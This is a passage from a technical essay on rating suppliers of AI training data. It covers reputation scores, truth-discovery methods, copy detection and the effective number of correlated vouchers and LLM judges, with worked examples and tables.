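EigenTrust gives Alice the same local scores in both scenarios. Charlie gets 0.9 whether 9 or 900 of his ratings were positive, and David gets 0 whether his record is terrible or mixed. Simone and colleagues instead place the average rating on a scale from 0 (all bad) to 1 (all good), with neutral at 0.5. A seller's reputation is a weighted average of the central authority's opinion and everyone's ratings, with each rater weighted in proportion to their reputation. They normalise these weights but not the ratings, and prove that the equations always have exactly one solution between 0 and 1.

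This seems clearly better for a developer that needs a pass mark and not just a ranking. The result still isn't a probability, and a single positive rating gives a local score of 1, so scores based on few ratings remain unreliable. Using Jøsang and Ismail's beta rule for the local scores would help, because it pulls those scores towards 1/2, the neutral point.

### Has anyone scored training-data suppliers this way?

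Nobody appears to be using vouching scores to rate suppliers of AI training data or the sites that host it. The closest study, *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (Yamamoto and Hayashi, 2025), compared five reputation systems, including PageRank, in a simulated market with 2,000 data providers and 2,000 buyers. Prices tracked quality best under PeerTrust, which, like EigenTrust, weights feedback by the reputation of whoever gives it. The study modeled buyers' preferences on 500 users of Kaggle, a site for data competitions, and treated their votes for datasets as purchases because Kaggle has no sales records. People may vote much more freely than they spend, so the result is weak evidence about real buyers.

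Related methods are used elsewhere in AI. *EigenBench* (2025) applies EigenTrust to language models that judge one another's answers. *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024) covers federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. It describes schemes that combine the opinions of several organisers into a reputation for each participant. These schemes are closer than EigenBench to rating data suppliers, but they rate each participant largely by the model updates it sends.

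Researchers have also tried choosing training data by PageRank, using web links in place of vouching. *DataComp-LM* (2024) divided web text into five groups by the PageRank of its source sites and trained models on each group. All five groups did worse on a set of benchmarks (26.1 to 27.3) than a random sample (27.8). In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) also found no benefit from a measure closely related to PageRank. They improved results from 39.8% to 41.4% across 23 tasks by taking half their text from sites that connect different parts of the web and half from sites at the edges. This suggests that a site's position is a better guide to the kind of text it has than to the quality of that text.

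A link-based score already influences what goes into training data, because Common Crawl uses one to decide which sites to crawl and how deeply. The score, harmonic centrality, is high for sites that many others can reach in a few links. In a Common Crawl Foundation study, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated crawls limited to 10% of the available pages. Crawling sites in order of this score collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling them in random order, depending on which automatic classifier judged quality. A crawl with perfect knowledge of each site's quality would have collected 4 to 8 times as many as the random order.

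Ostendorff then tried sampling three pages per site and fully crawling the sites whose samples looked best. With small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling every site to the same depth, while favouring central sites made little difference. These results don't show that real vouching would fail, because a site can link to another without vouching for its reliability. But if a few samples predict quality so much better than a site's position in the link graph, a developer should probably test a supplier's data before building an elaborate vouching graph.

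### Shared audits in software

Programmers have a simpler way to use one another's judgement. Most software depends on packages that strangers wrote, and few teams can inspect them all. Cargo-vet, a Mozilla tool for the programming language Rust, lets a project record which packages it has audited and the criteria it used, such as whether a package is safe to run. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains how a project can also import audits from other projects it trusts. A central registry lists audits from well-known organisations, and the tool suggests any that would cover packages the project still needs audited.

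If one project imports a second project's audits, it does not get those that the second imported from a third. Mozilla made this restriction to keep trust relationships "direct and easy to reason about". It also removes the circularity, because the tool has no scores to compute and each project decides whose audits to accept.

A developer could import V's audit of A's dataset in the same way, as long as the audit gave the dataset's hash and the tests V ran. The developer would not automatically accept opinions that V had borrowed from others. But someone has to have done the audit, and a dataset of several billion pages is much harder to inspect than a typical software package. V also resells A's data, so the developer might prefer an audit from someone who doesn't.

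## Can suppliers be scored by comparing the data they deliver?

A developer that buys overlapping data from several suppliers can also compare what they deliver, without relying on their opinions of one another. Suppose suppliers V, W and X each sell it a table of the years in which regulators first approved various medicines. If V and W give 1998 for a medicine and X gives 1989, at least one of those years is wrong.

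To choose between the years, the developer would like to know which firms are usually right, but to find that out it needs the true years. A vouching graph has a similar circularity, but here it runs through the data, because a record is credible if credible suppliers provide it, and a supplier is credible if its records are. Truth discovery methods estimate both together. Most start with a guess about the suppliers, use it to score the records, use those scores to revise the guess, and repeat until the scores barely change.

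### Two rounds of a simple loop

Dai and colleagues designed one of these loops for database records. Simplified, it has four steps:

1. Group the records that describe the same thing in nearly the same way, so that a typing error doesn't split them.
2. Score each group by combining the support of its members.
3. Lower the score of any group that another group contradicts. Users write the rules for this, for example that two people can't share a social security number.
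4. Give each supplier the average score of its records, then return to step 2.

The formula for the second step is

score = 1 − ∏(1 − *t* × *sim*)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the records in the group. Each record's *t* is its current trust score, which it first gets from its supplier. The factor *sim* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for large groups whose members differ little. For exact matches it is 1, if we leave out a discount that Dai and colleagues apply to records that travelled by similar routes. The result is then the chance that the suppliers are not all wrong, provided that they err independently. Two suppliers at 0.5 who agree give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and ten give 0.999.

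The third step converts each score into τ = −ln(1 − *t*) and adds a conflict term proportional to the rival group's τ. Dai and colleagues describe conflict as lowering trust, so this term has to be negative. *Comparative Study of Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Data Based on Data Provenance* (Gurjar and Moon, 2016), a review of such methods, describes the effect in the same way. The example below therefore subtracts a tenth of the rival's τ. In the original method, the weight depends on how far apart the two groups are and how large the rival is.

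All three suppliers start with a score of 0.5. V and W agree on the first medicine, and X differs. For the second medicine, V gives 2004, X gives 2007 and W has no entry.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine: 1998 (V and W) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| First medicine: 1989 (X) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Second medicine: 2004 (V) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Second medicine: 2007 (X) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
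| Supplier V | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Supplier W | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Supplier X | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

In the first round, V and X tie on the second medicine. In the second round, each record starts from its supplier's new score. V now has a higher score than X because it agreed with W about a different medicine, so V's year for the second medicine ranks first without any new evidence about that medicine. Truth discovery is attractive mainly because it can settle questions on which a simple vote would be tied.

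The example also shows that a supplier can raise its score by leaving out records that others might contest. W ranks above V only because it had no entry for the disputed medicine. A version that subtracts also needs a floor, because X's year for the first medicine would score below 0 by the fourth round.

In speed tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing and grouping the largest set of synthetic records took less than two minutes, and the scoring rounds then took less than a second. These tests don't measure how well the loop finds the truth.

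### Updating scores as new data arrives

A supplier that delivers every month needs a score that changes with each delivery. Lim and colleagues use this rule for sensor networks:

new score = *c* × old score + (1 − *c*) × average score of the new data

They set *c* to 1/2 in their tests. With that setting, a supplier's score of 0.8 would fall to 0.6 after a batch averaging 0.4, and to 0.5 after a second such batch. With *c* at 0.9, it would fall only to 0.76 and then 0.72. The rule doesn't count past deliveries, so the score of a supplier with a thousand good batches falls as fast as that of a supplier with two. Jøsang and Ismail's beta rule does count them, so it seems better for a long relationship with a supplier.

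The score of each new reading is also a mixture, half from the scores of the sensors and relays that handled it and half from how close it is to other readings of the same event. To measure closeness, Lim and colleagues fit a normal curve to the readings and give each one the share of the area under the curve that lies at least as far from the mean as it does. A reading at the mean gets 1, one a standard deviation away gets 0.32, and one two standard deviations away gets 0.05. They then adjust these values slightly according to the routes the readings took.

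In a test on a simulated network, trust scores fell when random wrong values were introduced and rose again once correct values resumed. This was an easy case because one sensor produced noise while the others reported the same event correctly. A data supplier's errors are more likely to be systematic, and other suppliers may share them.

### Ranking websites by their facts

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2008, applies the same circular reasoning to websites that disagree, for instance about who wrote a book. Gurjar and Moon explain that it also lets one claim partly support another, and that this support can be stronger in one direction than the other. For example, a claim that lists both of a book's authors might strongly support a claim that names only the first, but get less support from it.

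A later version by Gupta, Sun and Han handles sites that are reliable only on some subjects. Suppose one site is right about two books and wrong about two others, while a second site is wrong about the first two and right about three others. A single ranking puts the second site first for every book, including the two it gets wrong. The later version groups the books on which the same sites do well and ranks the sites separately for each group.

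Google applied truth discovery on a far larger scale. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) estimated the accuracy of websites from 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion pages. Each fact has a subject, a property and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. A site's accuracy is the probability that a value it gives is correct, so covering few facts does not lower it.

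The calculation assumes that each property has one true value. A source with accuracy *A* gives that value with probability *A*, and otherwise gives one of *n* wrong values, all equally likely. For example, two sources might give one birth year and a third another, with *A* = 0.8 for each source and *n* = 10. Each vote for a year then multiplies its relative weight by 0.8 / 0.02, or 40. The weights are 1,600 for the first year, 40 for the second and 1 for each of the nine others, so the first year gets a probability of 0.97. The method then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gave, and repeats the calculation.

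When sites vote two to one, the model gives the majority answer a probability close to 1, because it assumes that the sites are independent and that wrong answers are spread across many different values. Both assumptions fail when a particular mistake is common.

Google's researchers also had to account for their own software's mistakes, which were far more common than mistakes on the pages. In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs, some of them poor, produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", which looks like a tie. The model therefore estimates separately whether a page states a fact and whether the fact is true. A developer buying training data needs to make the same distinction, because otherwise it would blame the vendor when its own software misreads a column.

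About three quarters of the pages yielded fewer than five facts, which is too few to judge a page by. Dong and colleagues tried merging these small sources with others from the same site and splitting very large sources. This improved the results when the method had no known facts to start from. A developer could similarly score each of V's datasets separately when it has enough comparisons, and otherwise use a score for V as a whole.

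The method scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites, each with at least five facts thought to be correctly extracted. The researchers checked ten facts from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off topic, or because the software had misread them. A site about Hindi films, for example, can collect many correct but trivial facts by stating that each film is in Hindi. None of the sites failed for inaccuracy, defined as more than one wrong fact in ten.

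Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found accurate sites that few others link to. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. These checks are encouraging, but the researchers did not draw a comparable random sample of low-scoring sites, so the checks don't show how many accurate sites the method scored too low.

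When the researchers set each source's starting accuracy by checking its facts against Freebase, a public database, the model's mean squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, which may have exaggerated the improvement. These methods are hard to evaluate in general. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve of them, including TruthFinder, and used synthetic data to show that an evaluation with only a few known answers can be biased.

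### Which training data can a developer compare?

Comparison works best for labels. If V, W and X each mark whether the same 500 photographs show a tumour, the developer has three answers for every photograph, each drawn from a small set of options. Methods for estimating individual annotators' error rates from their disagreements are decades old. However, the developer has to pay for the overlap, because vendors normally sell different data and two collections with no items in common can't be compared. Disputed diagnoses are also a problem, since the true label may itself be a matter of opinion.

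Short factual statements also suit the method, provided that someone has matched the records that refer to the same thing. The method assumes that each question has one true answer, so when a question has several, such as who wrote a co-authored book, it treats correct answers as conflicting. Dong and colleagues accepted this assumption for simplicity, citing earlier work in which it had done little harm.

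Essays can be scored only in part. A developer could extract an essay's factual claims and compare them, as Google did with web pages, but this would not score the argument, the style or anything the writer left out. If the developer used Dai and colleagues' loop to compare whole essays, two essays on one subject would differ in so many words that each would form its own group. A group of one record keeps its starting score, so the loop would return the trust scores it began with unless the developer wrote a rule for contradictions between essays.

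Two correct programs can also share almost no code, so the developer would have to run both on the same inputs and compare the results. This tests what the programs do, but not whether they are readable or secure.

Truth discovery works worst for preference judgements, which developers collect by paying people to say which of two answers they prefer, and then use to train a model. If 70% of annotators like short answers and 30% like long ones, truth discovery will rate the 30% as less reliable, even though everyone answered honestly. A vendor hired to collect views from an under-represented country might lose its contract because those views differ from the majority's.

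Even where comparison works, it may not identify the supplier at fault. V and W both buy from A. If their copies of one of A's records differ, at least one of the two suppliers has probably changed the record or is selling an old version. If the copies match, the developer learns that both suppliers passed on A's record faithfully, but not whether it is true.

### Language models as readers of evidence

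Language models can read text that older software could not easily turn into records, and recent research has tested using them to assess facts and sources. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) used models, mainly OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, to choose among conflicting values, and compared the results with those of voting and older truth-discovery methods. Its test data still consisted of short records, including author lists from 894 sources on the bookselling site AbeBooks.

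*TRACE* (2025) avoids comparison by training a model with about a billion parameters to score an article's reliability between 0.1 and 1 from its text alone. The test articles came from sites that were not in the training data, so the model could not rely on memorized site scores. This approach could rate a supplier whose data overlaps with nobody else's. But a small model that uses only the text has little chance of detecting a false date in a well-written article, whereas a comparison with two other suppliers might expose the error.

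Models also make poor use of the information they have about sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading claims from different sources. The size of the change correlated at 0.07 with the source's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability, and bigger and newer models did no better. When asked to rate the sources, however, models gave scores that correlated at 0.41 with the actual reliability ratings. A developer that uses a model to settle conflicts between suppliers should therefore probably ask it to rate each supplier, then use those ratings to weight the suppliers' claims itself, instead of relying on the model to weight them while reading.

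None of these three studies scores the suppliers of a training set by comparing the data they deliver, and nobody appears to have published such a trial for language-model data.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose X was right and regulators approved the first medicine in 1989. Every number in the worked example stays the same, because the calculation never uses the true year. X's score falls to 0.35 for a correct answer, and V and W gain from an error. The method then rejects X's answer about the second medicine, which may also be right. Each further round makes this worse by giving the majority more weight against X.

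When labels are yes-or-no, comparing them can't rule out that every supplier is usually wrong. Suppliers V, W and X might label comments as abusive or harmless, each with 90% accuracy. Any set of labels they deliver would be just as likely if every true label were reversed and each supplier were wrong 90% of the time. Truth discovery methods favor the first explanation because they assume that suppliers are right more often than not. Google's model, for example, has a default starting accuracy of 0.8.

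That assumption is usually reasonable, but it tends to fail on the records where a careful supplier is most valuable. When regulators lower the maximum dose of a drug, the first vendor to update its table will contradict all the others. A specialist vendor may also reject a misconception that general-purpose vendors have copied from the web. Lim and colleagues expect the score of a lone correct reading to recover once other sensors confirm it. Other vendors may take months to confirm a correction, and by then the developer may have discarded the data and trained the model.

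Their scoring rule can also penalize an outlier severely. If nine sensors read 20 degrees and one reads 25, the mean is 20.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Before any adjustment for routes, the nine sensors each get a trust score of 0.74 and the tenth gets 0.003. If the nine share a calibration fault, the only correct reading gets almost no trust. Lim and colleagues write that users can safely conclude that such an outlier is wrong, but this claim is too strong for sensors or suppliers that might share a fault.

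An experiment with language models shows the same failure. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, had 13 agents built on five base models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest group, six agents running on Llama 3.2, answered 43% to 49% of questions correctly, compared with 76% to 83% for the four agents running on Qwen 2.5. The Llama agents often agreed with one another, even when they were wrong. Established truth-discovery methods ranked them as the most reliable and chose fewer correct answers than a simple majority vote, which got 62.4% of 160 questions right.

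The same methods worked when the agents' errors were independent, so the shared errors caused the failure. Of the evidence here, this is the closest to how training data is labelled, because vendors can use language models to draft labels. If V and W both used the same weak model and X employed experts, the loop could well rank X last. Berti-Equille also found that, on three of the four benchmarks, picking the agent that did best on just 20 questions with known answers beat every method of combining the agents' answers.

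## When do several vouchers count as one?

The six Llama agents in Berti-Equille's experiment outvoted better agents because the six made the same mistakes. V and W could mislead the developer in a similar way. Each is a voucher for the data it sells, meaning it states that the data is reliable, but both bought that data from A. Their agreement is strong evidence only to the extent that they are independent, meaning that if one is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong.

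### Two vendors with one aggregator

Suppose V and W each deliver a copy of the same batch. By the product rule, V's copy has a 0.684 chance of coming through every step sound, and W's has a 0.648 chance (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the two routes failed independently, the chance that at least one copy is sound would be

1 − (1 − 0.684) × (1 − 0.648) = 0.889

But if C or A spoils the batch, both copies are bad. C and A both do their steps properly 72% of the time, and only then does it help to have two vendors. The right figure is

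0.72 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.716

Buying from W as well as V therefore raises the chance of getting at least one good copy from 0.684 to 0.716. The chance that both copies are bad is 0.284, about two and a half times what the first calculation implies. A hundred more vendors supplied by A couldn't raise the chance of a good copy above 0.72, but one vendor with its own crawl and aggregator could raise it to 0.889, even if it were no better than W overall.

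Having one sound copy also helps only if the developer can tell which copy it is, and comparing the two won't settle that.

### The effective number of vouchers

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much a group of vouchers is worth. It uses the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the vouchers are always wrong together. For *n* vouchers in which every pair has the same correlation,

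effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent verdicts divides the variance of a single verdict by *n*. If the verdicts have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large, the same as for a smaller number of independent verdicts. As *n* grows, this effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

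| Correlation | 2 vouchers | 10 vouchers | 100 vouchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The failures of V's and W's routes have a correlation of about 0.78, so the two vendors are worth about 1.13 independent ones.

The effective number measures only how much an average varies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. They also show that a single average correlation can hide a majority that shares the same flaw. If five of nine auditors use a tool that fails on Swahili text, those five would win every vote on Swahili data. The average correlation may still look modest, because only 10 of the 36 pairs of auditors share the tool.

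### Routes with nothing in common

The most direct remedy is to look for vouchers whose routes share no firm. *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems* (Reiter and Stubblebine, 1997) developed this idea for public keys. To check that a key belongs to its supposed owner, a user can follow a chain of certificates in which each key holder vouches for the next. One false certificate makes the chain unreliable, so the paper proposes finding several disjoint paths, which are short chains with no intermediary in common.

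By this test, V and W provide only one route, because A is on both. The developer also has to trace the routes back beyond C to the open web, because if it stopped at C, it would treat C as the common endpoint and wouldn't count it as a shared weakness.

Reiter and Stubblebine also offer a looser test, which counts the fewest intermediaries that would have to fail to break every route. Suppose one route uses firms P and Q, another uses Q and R, and a third uses P and R. Any two of these routes share a firm, but if only one firm fails, the route that doesn't use it still works. The developer would have some protection that a search for disjoint routes would miss.

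Finding the largest set of disjoint paths is NP-hard if paths may have up to four intermediaries, or any higher fixed limit, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Reiter and Stubblebine therefore used shortcuts, such as repeatedly choosing the path whose members have the fewest connections and then deleting those members from the network. They tested these shortcuts on parts of a network of 7,529 keys from PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email. When a shortcut missed the largest set, it usually fell short by one path. The shortcuts could never report more disjoint paths than existed.

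A developer with a few dozen suppliers could probably do the exact computation. Its larger problem is that the records may be missing or may not show that two suppliers are connected. Reiter and Stubblebine admit that a computer can't detect that two key holders are close friends. It also couldn't detect that two labelling firms have the same owner, or hire the same people, unless somebody had recorded this.

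### Counting signatures

PGP users have long relied on a simpler rule. In GnuPG, a free version of the system, a key counts as valid if the user, one fully trusted person, or three marginally trusted people have signed it. The signers' own keys must be valid, and the chain back to the user can have at most five steps.

The rule doesn't require the three marginal signers to be independent. If each would wrongly approve a false key 10% of the time, three independent signers would all approve it once in a thousand cases, but three colleagues who skip the same identity check might all approve it in one case in ten. A developer that accepted any dataset backed by three moderately trusted suppliers would have the same problem if all three resold A's data.

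Sequoia PGP's *Crate sequoia_wot*, the documentation for a newer program, describes a rule that accounts for some of this overlap. Each certificate has a capacity set by how far its issuer trusts the next party, and a route can carry only as much trust as its lowest-capacity certificate allows. In one example, two routes could carry 40 and 60 separately, but both start with the same certificate, which has a capacity of 90. Together they therefore carry 90 instead of 100, and full trust requires 120.

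If the developer gave the link from C to A a capacity of 0.8, V and W together could never carry more than 0.8. But capacities apply to links, not firms. If A bought from two crawl operators and sold to two vendors, two routes could pass through A without sharing a link. The program would then add the two routes in full, although A could spoil the data on both.

The program also assumes that evidence from separate links is independent. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022) treats trust as an amount of evidence rather than a probability, partly because an adversary lies when it is advantageous, not at random. Measured correlation is of limited use for the same reason, since suppliers whose past errors were unrelated can still agree to deceive a buyer later.

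### Adding or averaging opinions

Subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, has different rules for combining opinions from independent and dependent sources. *Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018) recommends cumulative fusion when each source brings new evidence, as when separate sensors check a person's fingerprint, voice and face. Averaging fusion suits sources that have seen the same evidence, such as jurors at one trial. To choose between them, the developer can ask whether hearing the same opinion twice should make it more confident.

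Suppose V and W have each tested eight of A's batches and found seven good. Cumulative fusion adds their counts, while averaging fusion takes the mean:

| Rule | Good batches | Bad batches | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 14 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Averaging | 7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Cumulative fusion is right if the vendors tested 16 different batches, and averaging is right if they tested the same eight. The wrong choice matters more when there are more vendors. If ten vendors report on the same eight batches, cumulative fusion cuts the uncertainty to 0.02 because it treats them as 80 different batches.

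Neither rule gives the right count when the vendors' batches partly overlap. If both vendors tested four of the same batches, the developer has evidence about 12 batches, not 8 or 16. If the vendors list the hash of every batch they tested, the developer can count each batch once and does not need either rule.

Averaging also gives weight to sources that know nothing. If W had never tested A's data, averaging its empty opinion with V's would lower A's score from 0.80 to 0.75. For such cases, Jøsang offers weighted fusion, which gives more weight to opinions with less uncertainty and would leave V's opinion unchanged. This seems better for a developer, since W's ignorance is not a reason to trust A's data less.

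The order in which opinions are combined also affects the result. Suppose three vendors have seen eight, eight and two good batches. The average is six, but averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives five. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) gives formulas that combine all the opinions at once, and corrects earlier formulas that could divide by zero when some sources reported no uncertainty. In the corrected version, an opinion with no uncertainty represents infinite evidence and overrides every opinion with some uncertainty. A developer should therefore calculate each voucher's uncertainty from the number of tests and never let the voucher state it.

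### Shared mistakes as signs of copying

When suppliers don't reveal their sources, the mistakes they share may still be evidence of copying. Two accurate suppliers will often agree because both are right, but they are unlikely to give the same unusual wrong answer unless one copied the other or both copied a third party. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, presents a method for detecting copying based on this idea.

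In one example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers, and only one source gets them all right. Three others give the same wrong employers for three of the researchers, so a majority vote gets those researchers' employers wrong. A method that detects the copying can count the three sources as little more than one.

A simplified calculation shows why errors are so revealing. Assume that each source is right 80% of the time and that each question has ten wrong answers, all equally likely. Compare two independent sources with a pair in which one copies 80% of its answers from the other:

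| What the two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | × 0.2 |

If two sources shared two right answers and three wrong ones, the odds of copying would rise more than 90,000-fold. A shared mistake is much weaker evidence when the labels are yes-or-no, because there is only one possible wrong answer. It raises the odds only about fourfold, so the developer would need many more shared mistakes.

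The calculation can also mistake a popular misconception for copying, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. It requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the method has to jointly estimate which answers are true and which sources copied. If most sources copy the same error, a poor starting guess could lead the method to classify the error as true and those sources as accurate.

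A copier's data can still be useful, since the copier may add its own records or check those it copies. It can be hard to tell which source is the copier, but this matters little if the developer only wants to count its vouchers. If V and W share dozens of odd errors, they count as roughly one source for that material, whether V copied W or both bought from A.

### A discount that vanishes for exact copies

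The record-scoring loop of Dai and colleagues tries to account for shared routes directly. It compares two routes by counting how many parties would have to change to turn one into the other:

path similarity = (length of longer route − number of changes) / length of longer route

The routes C–A–V and C–A–W have three parties each and differ in one, so their similarity is 2/3. The method then gives each record in a group a weight. The first gets 1, and each later record gets 1 minus its highest similarity to a record already weighted. For V and W the weights are 1 and 1/3, and their average, called ω, is 2/3. This enters the formula for how strongly the *N* records in a group support one another:

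*sim* = *e* to the power −*d* / (*N* × ω)

Here *d* is the largest difference between any two records in the group. A smaller ω should reduce the support, but if the records are identical, *d* is 0 and *sim* is 1 whatever ω is. The discount therefore disappears for exact copies, where the developer most needs it. If V and W start with their route scores of 0.684 and 0.648 and deliver identical records, those records score 0.889, the same as if the routes were independent.

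The discount is small even when the records differ slightly. One wrong letter in a ten-letter name produces a difference of 0.1. Two records that differ by this much and each start at 0.5 score 0.73 if their routes have nothing in common and 0.70 if their routes are identical. If one supplier had sent the same record twice, once with a typing error, the score should have stayed at 0.5.

One possible repair is to raise each failure probability to the power of its weight, so that W's 0.352 becomes 0.352^(1/3). The combined score is then 1 − 0.316 × 0.352^(1/3), or 0.78. A second record from the same route would have a weight of 0 and add nothing. The score of 0.78 is still above the correct 0.716, because the similarity measure counts names and does not account for which of the shared firms is most likely to fail. When the developer has a figure for each step, it should include the shared steps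 in the calculation only once, as in the first example.

### Crawls, auditors and model judges

Shared sources are common in AI data. Suppose three firms each filter the same Common Crawl release and sell the result. Their filters may fail independently, but a false statement in that release could reach all three datasets, and a page the crawler missed would be absent from all three. Finding the same statement in each dataset is therefore little evidence that it is true.

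Auditors can be dependent even when they have no supplier in common. Suppose three auditors run the same detection tool, which misses 10% of bad batches. Each auditor then inspects the batches the tool didn't flag by hand and catches half of the bad ones, so each misses 5% overall. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about one bad batch in 8,000. Because the tool misses the same batches for all three, they miss one in 80.

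Researchers have measured this kind of dependence for language models, which developers increasingly use to judge data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random choice |
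|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would affect people too. But whatever the cause, a developer that relies on two models to catch each other's errors can miss the errors they share.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for models that shared a company. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

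Such similarity biases how a model judges other models' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key, that model overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A vendor that generates training examples with one model and checks them with a closely related one could therefore report a misleadingly low error rate.

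A later paper, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6.

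The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% predicted for independent judges. Across four datasets, the established vote-weighting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

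Many of these items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But the effective number was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. That estimate is rough because Kohli drew labels from a pool without following individual annotators.

Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on a task closer to training-data work, which was to choose the better of two answers. The next table shows three of their panels:

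| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models in the second row were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies evidently does not guarantee independence. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also came from different companies.

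Small open models shared few errors with the leading ones, so adding them to the panel roughly doubled its effective number. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A developer shouldn't replace a good voucher with a poor one just because the poor one makes different mistakes.

Ignoring dependence can also make a difference in quality look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues ran two statistical tests on repeated samples of 100 answer pairs to see whether one set of answers was better than the other. In up to 28% of the samples, the difference was significant under the test that treated every vote as separate evidence but not under the one that treated each pair of answers as a single observation. A developer comparing V's data with W's should count the items it has judged, not the votes.

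These studies measure correlations between models that judge text and answers, not between data vendors or human auditors, so a developer can't simply apply those correlations to V and W.

### What the developer would need to record

To measure dependence, the developer needs several vouchers' individual verdicts on the same items, along with the correct answers. Overall accuracy scores are not enough, because two vouchers that are each 95% accurate could make all their mistakes on the same items or on entirely different ones.

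The test set doesn't need to be huge if errors are common. In Kohli's study, the estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. Some of the test set's answers can also be wrong. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the correct answers at random, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

Accurate vouchers need a larger test set because they make fewer mistakes. If two vouchers are each wrong on 5% of 200 items, they will both be wrong on about 0.5 items on average if their errors are independent, and on about 5 if the correlation is 0.5. The developer could probably notice that difference. At an error rate of 1%, each voucher would make only about two mistakes, too few to tell much about whether their errors are correlated. The items should also cover each language and subject that matters, since vouchers may fail together only on some of them.

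Other records can reveal a shared cause of error before any errors appear. Each voucher should list the hashes of the batches it tested, the sources of the data, the tools and models it used with their versions, and the instructions it gave its reviewers. The developer should also know who owns and pays each voucher, and whether it saw anyone else's verdict before giving its own. A favourable report from W adds little if W approved A's data because V had already approved it.

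Without such records, the developer can use the figure for its best single route, which is 0.684 for V. Adding W can't reduce the chance that at least one copy is sound, so 0.684 is a safe minimum if the route scores are right. Here it is 0.032 below the correct answer, while assuming independence would overstate the chance by 0.173.

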